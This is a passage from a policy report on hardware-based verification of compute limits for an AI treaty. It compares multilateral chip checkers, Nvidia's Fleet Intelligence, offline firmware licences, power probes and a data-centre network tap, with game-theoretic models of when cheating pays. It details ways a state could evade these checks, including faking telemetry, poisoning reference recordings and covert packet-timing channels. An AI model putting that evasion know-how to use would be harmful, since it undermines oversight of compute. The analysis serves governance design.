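*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) compares these risks in a simple model. Each council member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", meaning they sign harmful changes and fail to sign good ones. The table applies the same assumptions to blocs A, B and C, where p is the chance that the checker's original code has a serious flaw.

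| Who can change the code | When the system fails | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The code is flawed | p |
| All three blocs together | All three are broken, or the code is flawed and one or two blocs are broken | 0.1% + 27% × p |
| Any two blocs | At least two are broken | 2.8% |

On these figures, unchangeable code is the best choice only if p is below about 0.14%. Between 0.14% and 10%, the blocs should require unanimity for repairs, and above 10% they should let any two of them make repairs. Short, formally verified boot code might be reliable enough to leave unchangeable, but a first attempt at a baseline that has to measure network connections almost certainly wouldn't be.

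The exact thresholds depend on the assumed 10%, and the model treats abuse by the approvers as no worse than a flaw in the code. Buterin also warns that council members may collude or fall victim to the same attack. If the blocs are likely to fail together, unchangeable code becomes more attractive. L2BEAT, which assesses rollups, similarly holds that a team should give up control when its operators have become a greater risk than bugs.

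The approvers could also have a much narrower power to make repairs. In the final stage of L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a security council may act only on serious errors that the blockchain can confirm. For example, the rollup Polygon zkEVM has an emergency mode for when two different proofs of the same transactions both pass as valid. Buterin would let the council choose only between the competing answers.

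The blocs could adapt this by having two teams write the baseline separately and storing both versions in every checker. If the versions gave different results for a workload, the approvers could decide which one to follow, but they couldn't write a third. This would fix the faulty connection measurement if only one team had made the mistake. It wouldn't help if both had, or if better training methods had made the baseline too loose.

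### Separate approval for numbers, code and the update rules

Most of the checker will have to be changeable, but some changes can be harder to make than others. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures to change a number within an agreed range than to approve new firmware. The three blocs could let any two of them move the limit between 10^25 and 10^26, but require all three to sign new code or a change to the update rules.

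Installing new code must require at least as many signatures as changing the update rules. If new code took two signatures and new update rules took three, blocs A and B could install code that no longer checks for C's signature. Designers could instead put the signature check in a separate layer that ordinary code can't alter, but then either nobody could repair that layer or the blocs would need another set of rules for changing it.

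Requiring every bloc to sign new code makes urgent repairs harder. If B is exploiting a flaw, it is the bloc most likely to refuse to sign the repair. Requiring fewer signatures for security repairs would be easy to abuse, because the checker can't verify that new code is a repair.

Waiting periods for code changes can help where signature thresholds don't. Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* proposes three independent methods of checking a rollup's results, two of which normally have to agree. The security council could change the code of one method immediately, but would have to wait 30 days to change the others, so a malicious council would control only one method during that month and users would have time to react. A checker could likewise run three separately written programs, accept the majority's decision, and allow immediate changes to only one.

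Buterin also suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks while the others prepare a repair. A similar rule could let any one bloc pause large training runs for two weeks. The blocs would have to limit how often each can do this, or one could stop the others' research indefinitely. The pause also wouldn't affect a bloc that had already bypassed its checkers.

### Reporting compliance or enforcing it

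The patching dilemma is severe because enforcement requires updates that owners can't refuse. Under an agreement that uses firmware only to report compliance, owners can reject a malicious update, and the other blocs can stop accepting certificates from a version found to have a flaw.

Enforcement makes promises more durable because no bloc can rewrite the rules alone. Unless B can defeat its checkers, it can't leave the agreement and immediately start a larger run on its existing chips. It first has to build accelerators without checkers, which gives A and C time to respond. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chip supply chain could be divided so that no bloc can make such accelerators alone.

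They think durable rules could be especially valuable to states that are militarily strong but falling behind in AI. Without reliable guarantees, such a state may feel pressure to use its military advantage before losing it.

The blocs could combine both forms. The checkers might block the most dangerous kinds of training, while developers would have to share verified test results for other powerful models. This would keep the enforced rules short and let people judge questions that a chip can't resolve.

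### One-sided failure

The greatest danger of enforcement is the one-sided failure described earlier, in which B secretly learns to bypass its checkers and then vetoes any change that would release A and C from the rules. A and C would then have to defeat their own checkers, which may take them much longer than it took B because they haven't prepared. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a failure could keep important states from joining.

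A and C have more time to react if B has to open every casing by hand than if B has found a firmware flaw. If A and C run the same firmware, they could use the flaw too, but only after they find out what it is.

Rules with a fixed end date would limit how long A and C stay bound. Under the six-month commitments described earlier, they would be bound for at most six months, provided B can't extend the rules by itself.

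The blocs could also make the limit easier to raise than to lower. If any two blocs could raise it for everyone, A and C could respond as soon as they discovered the cheating. This would also let any two blocs, but no single bloc, end the agreement. The approach works when the limit is a number, because the checker can verify that 10^27 is looser than 10^25. When the rule is a program, the checker generally can't determine whether a new version is looser than the old one.

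### When cheating pays

The two-state model that Aarne and Petrie use to estimate when cheating pays appeared earlier with fixed numbers. Its general form has three quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning an uncontrolled AI race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that such a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that breaks the agreement first wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

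Defeat and catastrophe both count as 0, and a state that catches its rival cheating abandons the agreement too. Cooperation therefore holds if

U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1.

With the earlier values of U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, P(W|D) has to be below 1/1.35, or 0.74.

Aarne and Petrie base the 10% risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous than that, and the respondents' estimates probably didn't include lesser catastrophes such as a war between great powers.

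The value of 1.5 is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put winning at 2 to 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep its present position would put it near 1. The table shows the effect of other values.

| U(W) | Highest P(W\|D) at 10% risk of catastrophe | At 30% risk | At 50% risk | Risk above which cheating never pays: 1 − 1/U(W) | Threshold printed in the report: 1/U(W) |
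|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | No limit | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 28% | 36% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The last column contains a mistake. Aarne and Petrie write that if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), cooperation is stable no matter how likely the cheat is to win. But if the cheat is certain to win, P(W|D) = 1, and cheating is worse than cooperating only if U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) must exceed 1 − 1/U(W).

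The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. If winning is worth 4 and the risk of catastrophe is 30%, any state with more than a 36% chance of winning would gain from cheating, though by the printed threshold no state would. The mistake in the threshold doesn't affect the result of 0.74.

### Which form is more stable

The model helps explain why Aarne and Petrie think reporting is probably more stable than enforcement. If A can respond to a violation immediately, B's chance of winning stays close to 50%. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, cooperation then holds as long as winning is worth less than about 2.2.

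Suppose instead that B has secretly bypassed enforced rules and has a 90% chance of winning because its rivals are still bound by them. Cooperation then holds only if winning is worth less than about 1.2, below the 1.5 that Aarne and Petrie assume.

This comparison favours reporting too strongly because the model has no term for the probability of finding a bypass. Any state can break the limit whenever it likes under a reporting agreement, but under enforcement it needs a working bypass. If the checkers are so well protected that nobody finds one, B never has its 90% chance of winning.

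Reporting also carries a risk that the agreement will collapse suddenly. All sides keep large numbers of accelerators that can run anything, and if the agreement fails they can use them for forbidden work the same day. A state with a million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 14 hours at top speed. Aarne and Petrie expect such a race to be extremely fast and dangerous. In their model, that extra danger makes cheating less attractive, but it can only deter governments that recognise it. Reporting would lose its advantage if such a short burst could win the race outright.

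The model simplifies the choice in other ways:

- It treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a cheat would need a 68% chance of winning instead of 74%.
- It allows only full cooperation or full defection. Real states might refuse one inspection or quietly study how to defeat a checker, and their rivals would have to decide how to respond.
- It doesn't let a state with a commanding lead slow down to make its work safer. A high risk of catastrophe may therefore deter a likely winner less than the inequality suggests.

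The same reasoning applies to joining the agreement. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, slightly more than it would expect from the agreement. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%, or if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to it.

An agreement may also survive a small violation if the offender has gained little. But finding one secret data centre would make others suspect there are more, so the offender might have to accept more intrusive inspections for a while.

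### Abuse of power

Even a stable agreement can give its approvers too much power. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. This protects those states from one another, but not a small state, company or political minority that all the approvers agree to restrict. Only limits that the approvers can't remove would protect these groups, but such limits can't be reliably repaired if they turn out to be flawed.

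In *d/acc*, Buterin objects that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. The World Health Organization, for example, took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Buterin also thinks that militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that governments exempt their own militaries from safety laws by default. This is why the weekly signatures would have to apply to every device. Firmware that can tell devices apart would make it much easier to exempt an army or punish a rival.

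Defenders reply that the alternatives may be worse. In the IFP essay, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that governments now have to choose between accepting misuse and monitoring people intrusively. A checker could confirm that a company followed a rule without revealing anything else. Petrie and colleagues add that major states would adopt a comprehensive agreement only if they thought AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and in that case they would probably impose some oversight anyway. An open system under several governments could be less intrusive than one that a single government runs in secret.

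This argument is strongest if the checkers arrive only after governments have reached that conclusion. If the hardware is already in place, new controls are easy to add, and a government may use them against much smaller dangers. Petrie and colleagues themselves note that whoever sets enforced rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices.

Reporting gives governments less direct control. Aarne and Petrie point out that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. But a government could pass a law that punishes refusal. They would therefore restrict any agreement to genuine threats to international security, and suggest that states write protections against abuse into their laws or even constitutions.

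Critics also worry that controls on data centres will eventually extend to ordinary computers, because a limit that kept pace with better training methods would within a few years be low enough for a single server to reach. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips and exempt personal devices. In *d/acc*, Buterin expects the nuisance of weekly signatures to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer hardware. Buterin also regards a hardware pause as a temporary measure, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

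## Vendor controls and off-chip checks as alternatives

Nobody has built an accelerator with a multilateral checker, so if blocs A, B and C signed their agreement today, they would need another way to verify compliance with the limit of 10^26 operations. They could rely on the monitoring a chip vendor already offers, add a licence check to the firmware of existing chips, or measure activity from outside the chip. All three options are closer to use than a checker, but the vendor's tool and the licences leave one party in charge, and the outside measurements can't stop a forbidden run.

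### What became of the 2025 prototypes

The *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* memo of August 2024 said that a concentrated effort could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in grants recommended within months of the memo. Most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the rest from the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. Earendil was to receive $1.34 million for work on security layers and standards, Amodo Design $1.23 million, TamperSec, the start-up that makes casings, $461,000, and university teams about $1 million.

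These sums are small for chip development. The IFP essay put the cost of a mature prototype at about $30 million, more than seven times as much. Longview Philanthropy has also announced a funding round of $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them.

The teams have built parts of the system. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing flexHEG prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements. Amodo Design now hosts an Nvidia H200 with measuring equipment, and two 2026 studies used this setup to test whether a GPU's power use reveals what it is doing. Power measurements are one of the "compliance inputs", as the memo calls them, that a checker would need. But the setup doesn't enforce any rules, and a year after the memo's deadline, no one has publicly demonstrated the complete system.

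### Two surveys from 2026

In the April 2026 survey, Ansari classed flexHEG as "requires R&D" and also rated the blocs' other options. The two higher ratings are "currently deployable", which means that working systems exist, and "near-term", which means that an option needs more engineering but no basic research. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

| Mechanism | Rating |
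|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Licensing by law, with reports from developers | Currently deployable |
| Licensing enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Locating chips by network delay, in software | Near-term |
| Remote shutdown | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
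| Inspectors in data centres | Currently deployable |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore the least developed. Ansari adds that controls on chips are feasible because very few companies can make advanced ones, and that this may change before the hardware is ready. For now, Ansari suggests using the chips' existing performance counters for domestic rules, where data centres have reason to cooperate, and keeping enclosed checkers for international agreements.

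One gap Ansari identified was that nobody had systematically tested whether workload classifiers still work when someone deliberately disguises a workload. Two of the classifier studies described earlier have since done so.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements by purpose, instead of rating metering, attestation or licensing individually. The purposes were controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, four include checks on the chip, and three include licences in firmware.

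They conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first task to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellite images can usually reveal a data centre above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. The table also shows how long each site would take, running at top speed, to reach the blocs' limits.

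| H100s | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for such a small building | 2 months | 6 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 19 months | 2 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 16 years | 19 months |

A site with 1,000 chips, small enough to escape satellites, would need well over a year to reach the original limit of 10^26. Once the blocs lower the limit to 10^25, the same site would need only two months. These estimates assume that the owner doesn't try to hide the site. If a state does, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Neither a checker nor any of the alternatives below would detect such a site if its chips were never registered.

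### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is the most widely used alternative. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The aim is to catch smuggling. The US Commerce Department audits exported chips, and the tool lets a provider show which chips it has and where they are. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery.

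TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how the system works:

1. The customer installs an open-source program, called an agent, on its servers.
2. The agent reads data about the GPUs, but can't change anything on them.
3. It sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
4. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, attestation also confirms that the components are genuine and correctly configured. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, works with the tool but doesn't have this feature.

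One weakness of the agent is that it runs on a server the customer controls. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent the readings that such software collects, or replay old ones from permitted work. Attestation makes it harder to pass off one GPU as another, but it doesn't prove that every reading is true.

The system estimates a chip's location from server data and the delay in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will do this in audits. In the general version that Ansari describes, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives after 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away. The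 owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

This method locates the key that signs the answer. If somebody extracts a chip's key and puts it in a computer near the trusted server, the chip itself can be anywhere.

A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, because a company can rent computing power in another country without importing chips. New Commerce Department rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the rules particularly affect Malaysia and Singapore.

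The table compares Fleet Intelligence with the checker that the blocs would want.

| | Fleet Intelligence | Multilateral checker |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Nvidia signs the GPU's firmware and the reference values for attestation | Several approvers sign the firmware and the rules |
| Who sees the data | Nvidia, and the US government in audits | The owner, who can show others a short certificate |
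| What it establishes | Which chips a provider has, and where | Whether a computation follows the rules |
| What it can stop | Nothing on the chip | A forbidden run |
| Who has to use it | Some providers outside the United States | Every party to the agreement |

If Nvidia's home country is bloc A, the tool gives A some information about chips in B and C, but B and C learn nothing about chips in A. It would also miss a training run of 10^27 operations on chips that are where they should be. Any penalty has to come from outside the chip, such as Nvidia ending supply to a provider. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures.

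### The Chip Security Act and the backdoor dispute

Nvidia's requirement is company policy, but the Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. The original version would require exporters to equip controlled AI chips with a way to verify their location, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. The bill left other security mechanisms, which might go further than tracking, for the government to study.

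The proposal soon had consequences in China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers. It cited the American calls for tracking features. Within days, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

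Reber also objected to American proposals for built-in controls. He argued that a hidden way to switch off a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile states would look for, and that it would damage trust in American technology. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber did not object to diagnostic software that customers knowingly agree to use.

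Fleet Intelligence fits that description, since its agent is open source and can only read data. But some neoclouds now have to install it.

The objection also applies to a multilateral checker, which would contain the kind of off-switch that Reber rejects. Supporters of the checker can partly answer the objection, because the switch would be public and no single government could use it. But they can't promise that the checker will have no flaws, and one serious flaw could affect every accelerator under the agreement.

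China's complaint is easier to answer with a checker than with a vendor's control. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but Chinese inspectors can't confirm it while the firmware and the chip's design are secret. They could inspect a checker if its design were open and observers were allowed in the factory.

### Offline licences in firmware

Petrie's 2024 design for offline licences could stop a chip from working, which Fleet Intelligence can't do. Of the designs that depend on a single authority, it is the most similar to the checker. It is meant to enforce export controls on chips that already exist, and it needs signed firmware, protection against reverting to older firmware, and a small secure memory. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, and Petrie estimated that chips like it could support licences within about a year.

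1. The manufacturer signs new firmware that contains the public key of a regulator.
2. The chip's owner asks the regulator for a licence for that particular chip.
3. The regulator decides whether the owner is still entitled to use it. If so, it signs a licence with the chip's identity, a serial number and a permitted amount of use.
4. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip never has to contact the regulator, which is why the licences are called "offline".
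5. The firmware checks the signature, the identity and the serial number. It then counts clock cycles, as described earlier, and stops the chip when the permitted amount is used up.

Because the firmware doesn't examine the computation, a licensed company could train a model of any size. The regulator would have to learn about a forbidden run in some other way and then refuse the next licence.

The regulator would also have to sign a licence for each chip every week. That comes to more than a million licences a year for a site with 20,000 accelerators, and about a billion for the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. A computer would have to issue them automatically, which would make that computer a valuable target for thieves.

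The RAND scheme mentioned earlier would slow an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping it. Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks chip features in a comparable way. At 1% speed, 20,000 H100s would take eight years to reach 10^26 operations. A million would take only two months, so a state with a very large stock of chips would need a stricter limit.

The blocs could fairly easily share control over the licences by having the firmware store three public keys instead of one and require two signatures on every licence. But Nvidia would still control the firmware and the reference values for attestation, so A's government could order it to exempt A's own chips from the licence check. To prevent this, the blocs would have to change whose signatures the chip accepts at startup, which is a central feature of the checker.

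Existing chips are also vulnerable to physical attacks because they don't have a casing that detects tampering. Petrie expected such attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Owners of chips that have already been sold also have no reason to install firmware that can switch the chips off.

### Measuring power from outside

An inspector's own sensor does not rely on the manufacturer's firmware or the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took ten million readings a second, but their classifier was almost as accurate when they kept only one reading in 256. That is about 39,000 readings a second, close to the rate of an ordinary audio recording, so a deployed sensor could be much simpler than the laboratory equipment.

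The slower rate may also make the probe more acceptable to the company. Gargiulo and Kulp mention attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights, and even users' text. Bloc B would want to be sure that A's probe can't do this.

A classifier has to be trained on examples of forbidden work, including any disguises that the inspectors can think of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a method that needs no such examples. The inspectors record the GPU's supply current while it does only the work that its operator has declared, such as answering customers' questions. This recording is the reference, and any later recording that differs too much from it sets off an alarm.

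In a day of testing, the monitor detected all 188 periods in which the GPU switched from declared work to hidden training, typically in three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used one GPU and a small model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises for the hidden training were not adapted to the detector.

The reference recording is the weak point, because the inspectors have to make it on the operator's hardware. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the readings in the recording exceed it. The original recording had 340 readings of five seconds each, or about 28 minutes. Adding 18 readings of training, a minute and a half, raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed every reading of one kind of hidden training. The hidden training ran alongside the declared work, and the GPU's driver divided the time between them. The inspectors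 would not notice, because the monitor raised no alarms on permitted work.

Inspectors might test the monitor by running an obvious training job. This exposes some faulty references, but not this one, because the monitor still detected more than 99% of ordinary training. The inspectors therefore have to know exactly what the GPU is doing while they record the reference.

For the blocs, a power probe is most useful at sites that are supposed to do no training. It can't count the total operations used to train one model across thousands of accelerators. It also requires physical access to every monitored machine, and probably inspectors who stay on site to guard the probes.

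### A tap at the data-centre boundary

Cankaya and colleagues proposed a different kind of outside check in June 2026. Their device, the Secure Gateway Device, records everything that enters or leaves a data centre in a form that reveals nothing at first but that the company can't change later. It is mainly designed for sites that answer customers' requests. If a company in bloc B runs such a site and bloc A wants to check it, the process looks like this:

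1. The two sides place gateways on all the fibres between the AI cluster and the outside world. In the standard arrangement, they sit just behind the point where the customers' encryption ends, so that they handle readable data.
2. Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with technical details such as port numbers. Some of these details can be chosen freely, so the company could hide messages in them. A part of the gateway called the warden overwrites them, with random numbers where necessary and fixed values elsewhere.
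3. A and B generate the random numbers together. As with the redundant processors described earlier, each commits to a number before either reveals one, so neither can control the result.
4. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Otherwise the company could send a message through the gaps between them.
5. A hash processor computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to A. The company keeps the full data.
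6. Later, A picks a few thousand of the hashes at random, enough by the sampling formula given earlier to expose widespread misreporting. The company has to send the matching data to a secure verification facility, which confirms that it produces the same hashes.
7. The facility repeats the computation there. If the declared model, given the recorded question, produces the recorded answer, the record is correct. A learns the result without seeing the data.

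### Why no shared processor is needed

Party A might suspect that party B's equipment hides messages, and B might suspect that A's equipment copies secrets. Normally, they would need a processor that both trust, which is very hard to produce. Cankaya and colleagues instead use optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre into two identical beams. A splitter runs no software, and an optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, so the party that receives the copy cannot interfere with the original.

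| Part | What could go wrong | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|
| Warden | It leaves room for hidden messages from the company | A's device compares the outgoing headers with the agreed random numbers |
| Hash processor, which A relies on | It sends A more than the hashes | The company receives a copy of everything on that fibre and computes the hashes itself |
| Timing of the hashes | The hash processor hides a message in the gaps between them | The company's own device releases the hashes on a schedule |
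| The company's timing device | It changes the hashes | A compares the output with the hashes that went in |

Each side can therefore use its own processors and check the other's. But with a checker, both sides have to trust the same chip, unless they build several and go by the majority result.

### What the tap leaves open

The gateway doesn't prevent forbidden work inside the data centre. A company could train a model past 10^26 operations there, but it would have trouble using the model. If the company served customers with it instead of the declared model, the answers would fail the replay. If it tried to send the weights out, they would appear in the recorded traffic. The blocs would need another method to detect the training itself, such as power measurement or further taps between the accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe those taps separately.

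The company could still leak a little data by varying the number of packets in each 10-millisecond interval. This could carry about 19 bits per interval, or 1.9 kilobits per second, so leaking a one-terabyte model would take over 130 years. The order of the packets could carry much more. The warden can greatly reduce both leaks by fixing the number and order of packets for each connection.

The company could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the point at which an answer breaks off. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs with about 96 real failures a day, this would send only around a kilobit a day, which is too little to steal a model but enough to send out a few yes-or-no answers from a secret computation.

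The main leak is still that the company can hide messages in answers that differ only by rounding. Exact replay would close this leak. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes the results of a large production model exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

Replay also requires a lot of storage. If each of those 200,000 GPUs produces 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up about 200 bytes once packaged for transmission, the company must store roughly seven petabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

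The scheme fails if data can leave the building by any route other than the gateway. Guards have to watch for hidden cables and for people carrying storage devices, and a determined company might send signals by radio or through the power lines. The gateway also does not limit secret messages coming in.

Nobody has tested the design in hardware. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical fibre at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. But other engineers have built wardens that work at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one server for the replay.

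Even a perfect gateway would only produce evidence. If B's company refused to hand over the data for a sample, A would know something was wrong, but the accelerators would keep running.

### How the options compare

The blocs could combine several of these methods, for example by using power probes to look for training inside a site whose outside traffic passes through a gateway. The table compares these methods with the checker as of December 2026.

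| Option | Whom or what the blocs have to trust | Readiness | Privacy | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia, the US government and partly the operator's own server | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | Data about the GPUs goes to Nvidia | None on the chip |
| Offline licences in firmware | The manufacturer and whoever signs the licences | A design that existing chips could probably support | The authority learns how much each chip is used, but not for what | Can stop or slow a chip, whatever it is computing |
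| Power probe | The inspectors' sensor and an honest reference recording | Laboratory tests on a single GPU | Shows the type of work, and a fast probe might reveal more | None |
| Network tap | Guards around the site and a secure facility for replay, but no shared processor | A design and a software simulation | The other side sees only hashes and the results of the replay | None |
| Multilateral checker | Enough of the approvers, the checker's makers and its casing | Separate parts, with no complete prototype | The owner can show a certificate and keep the rest secret | Can block a particular forbidden run |
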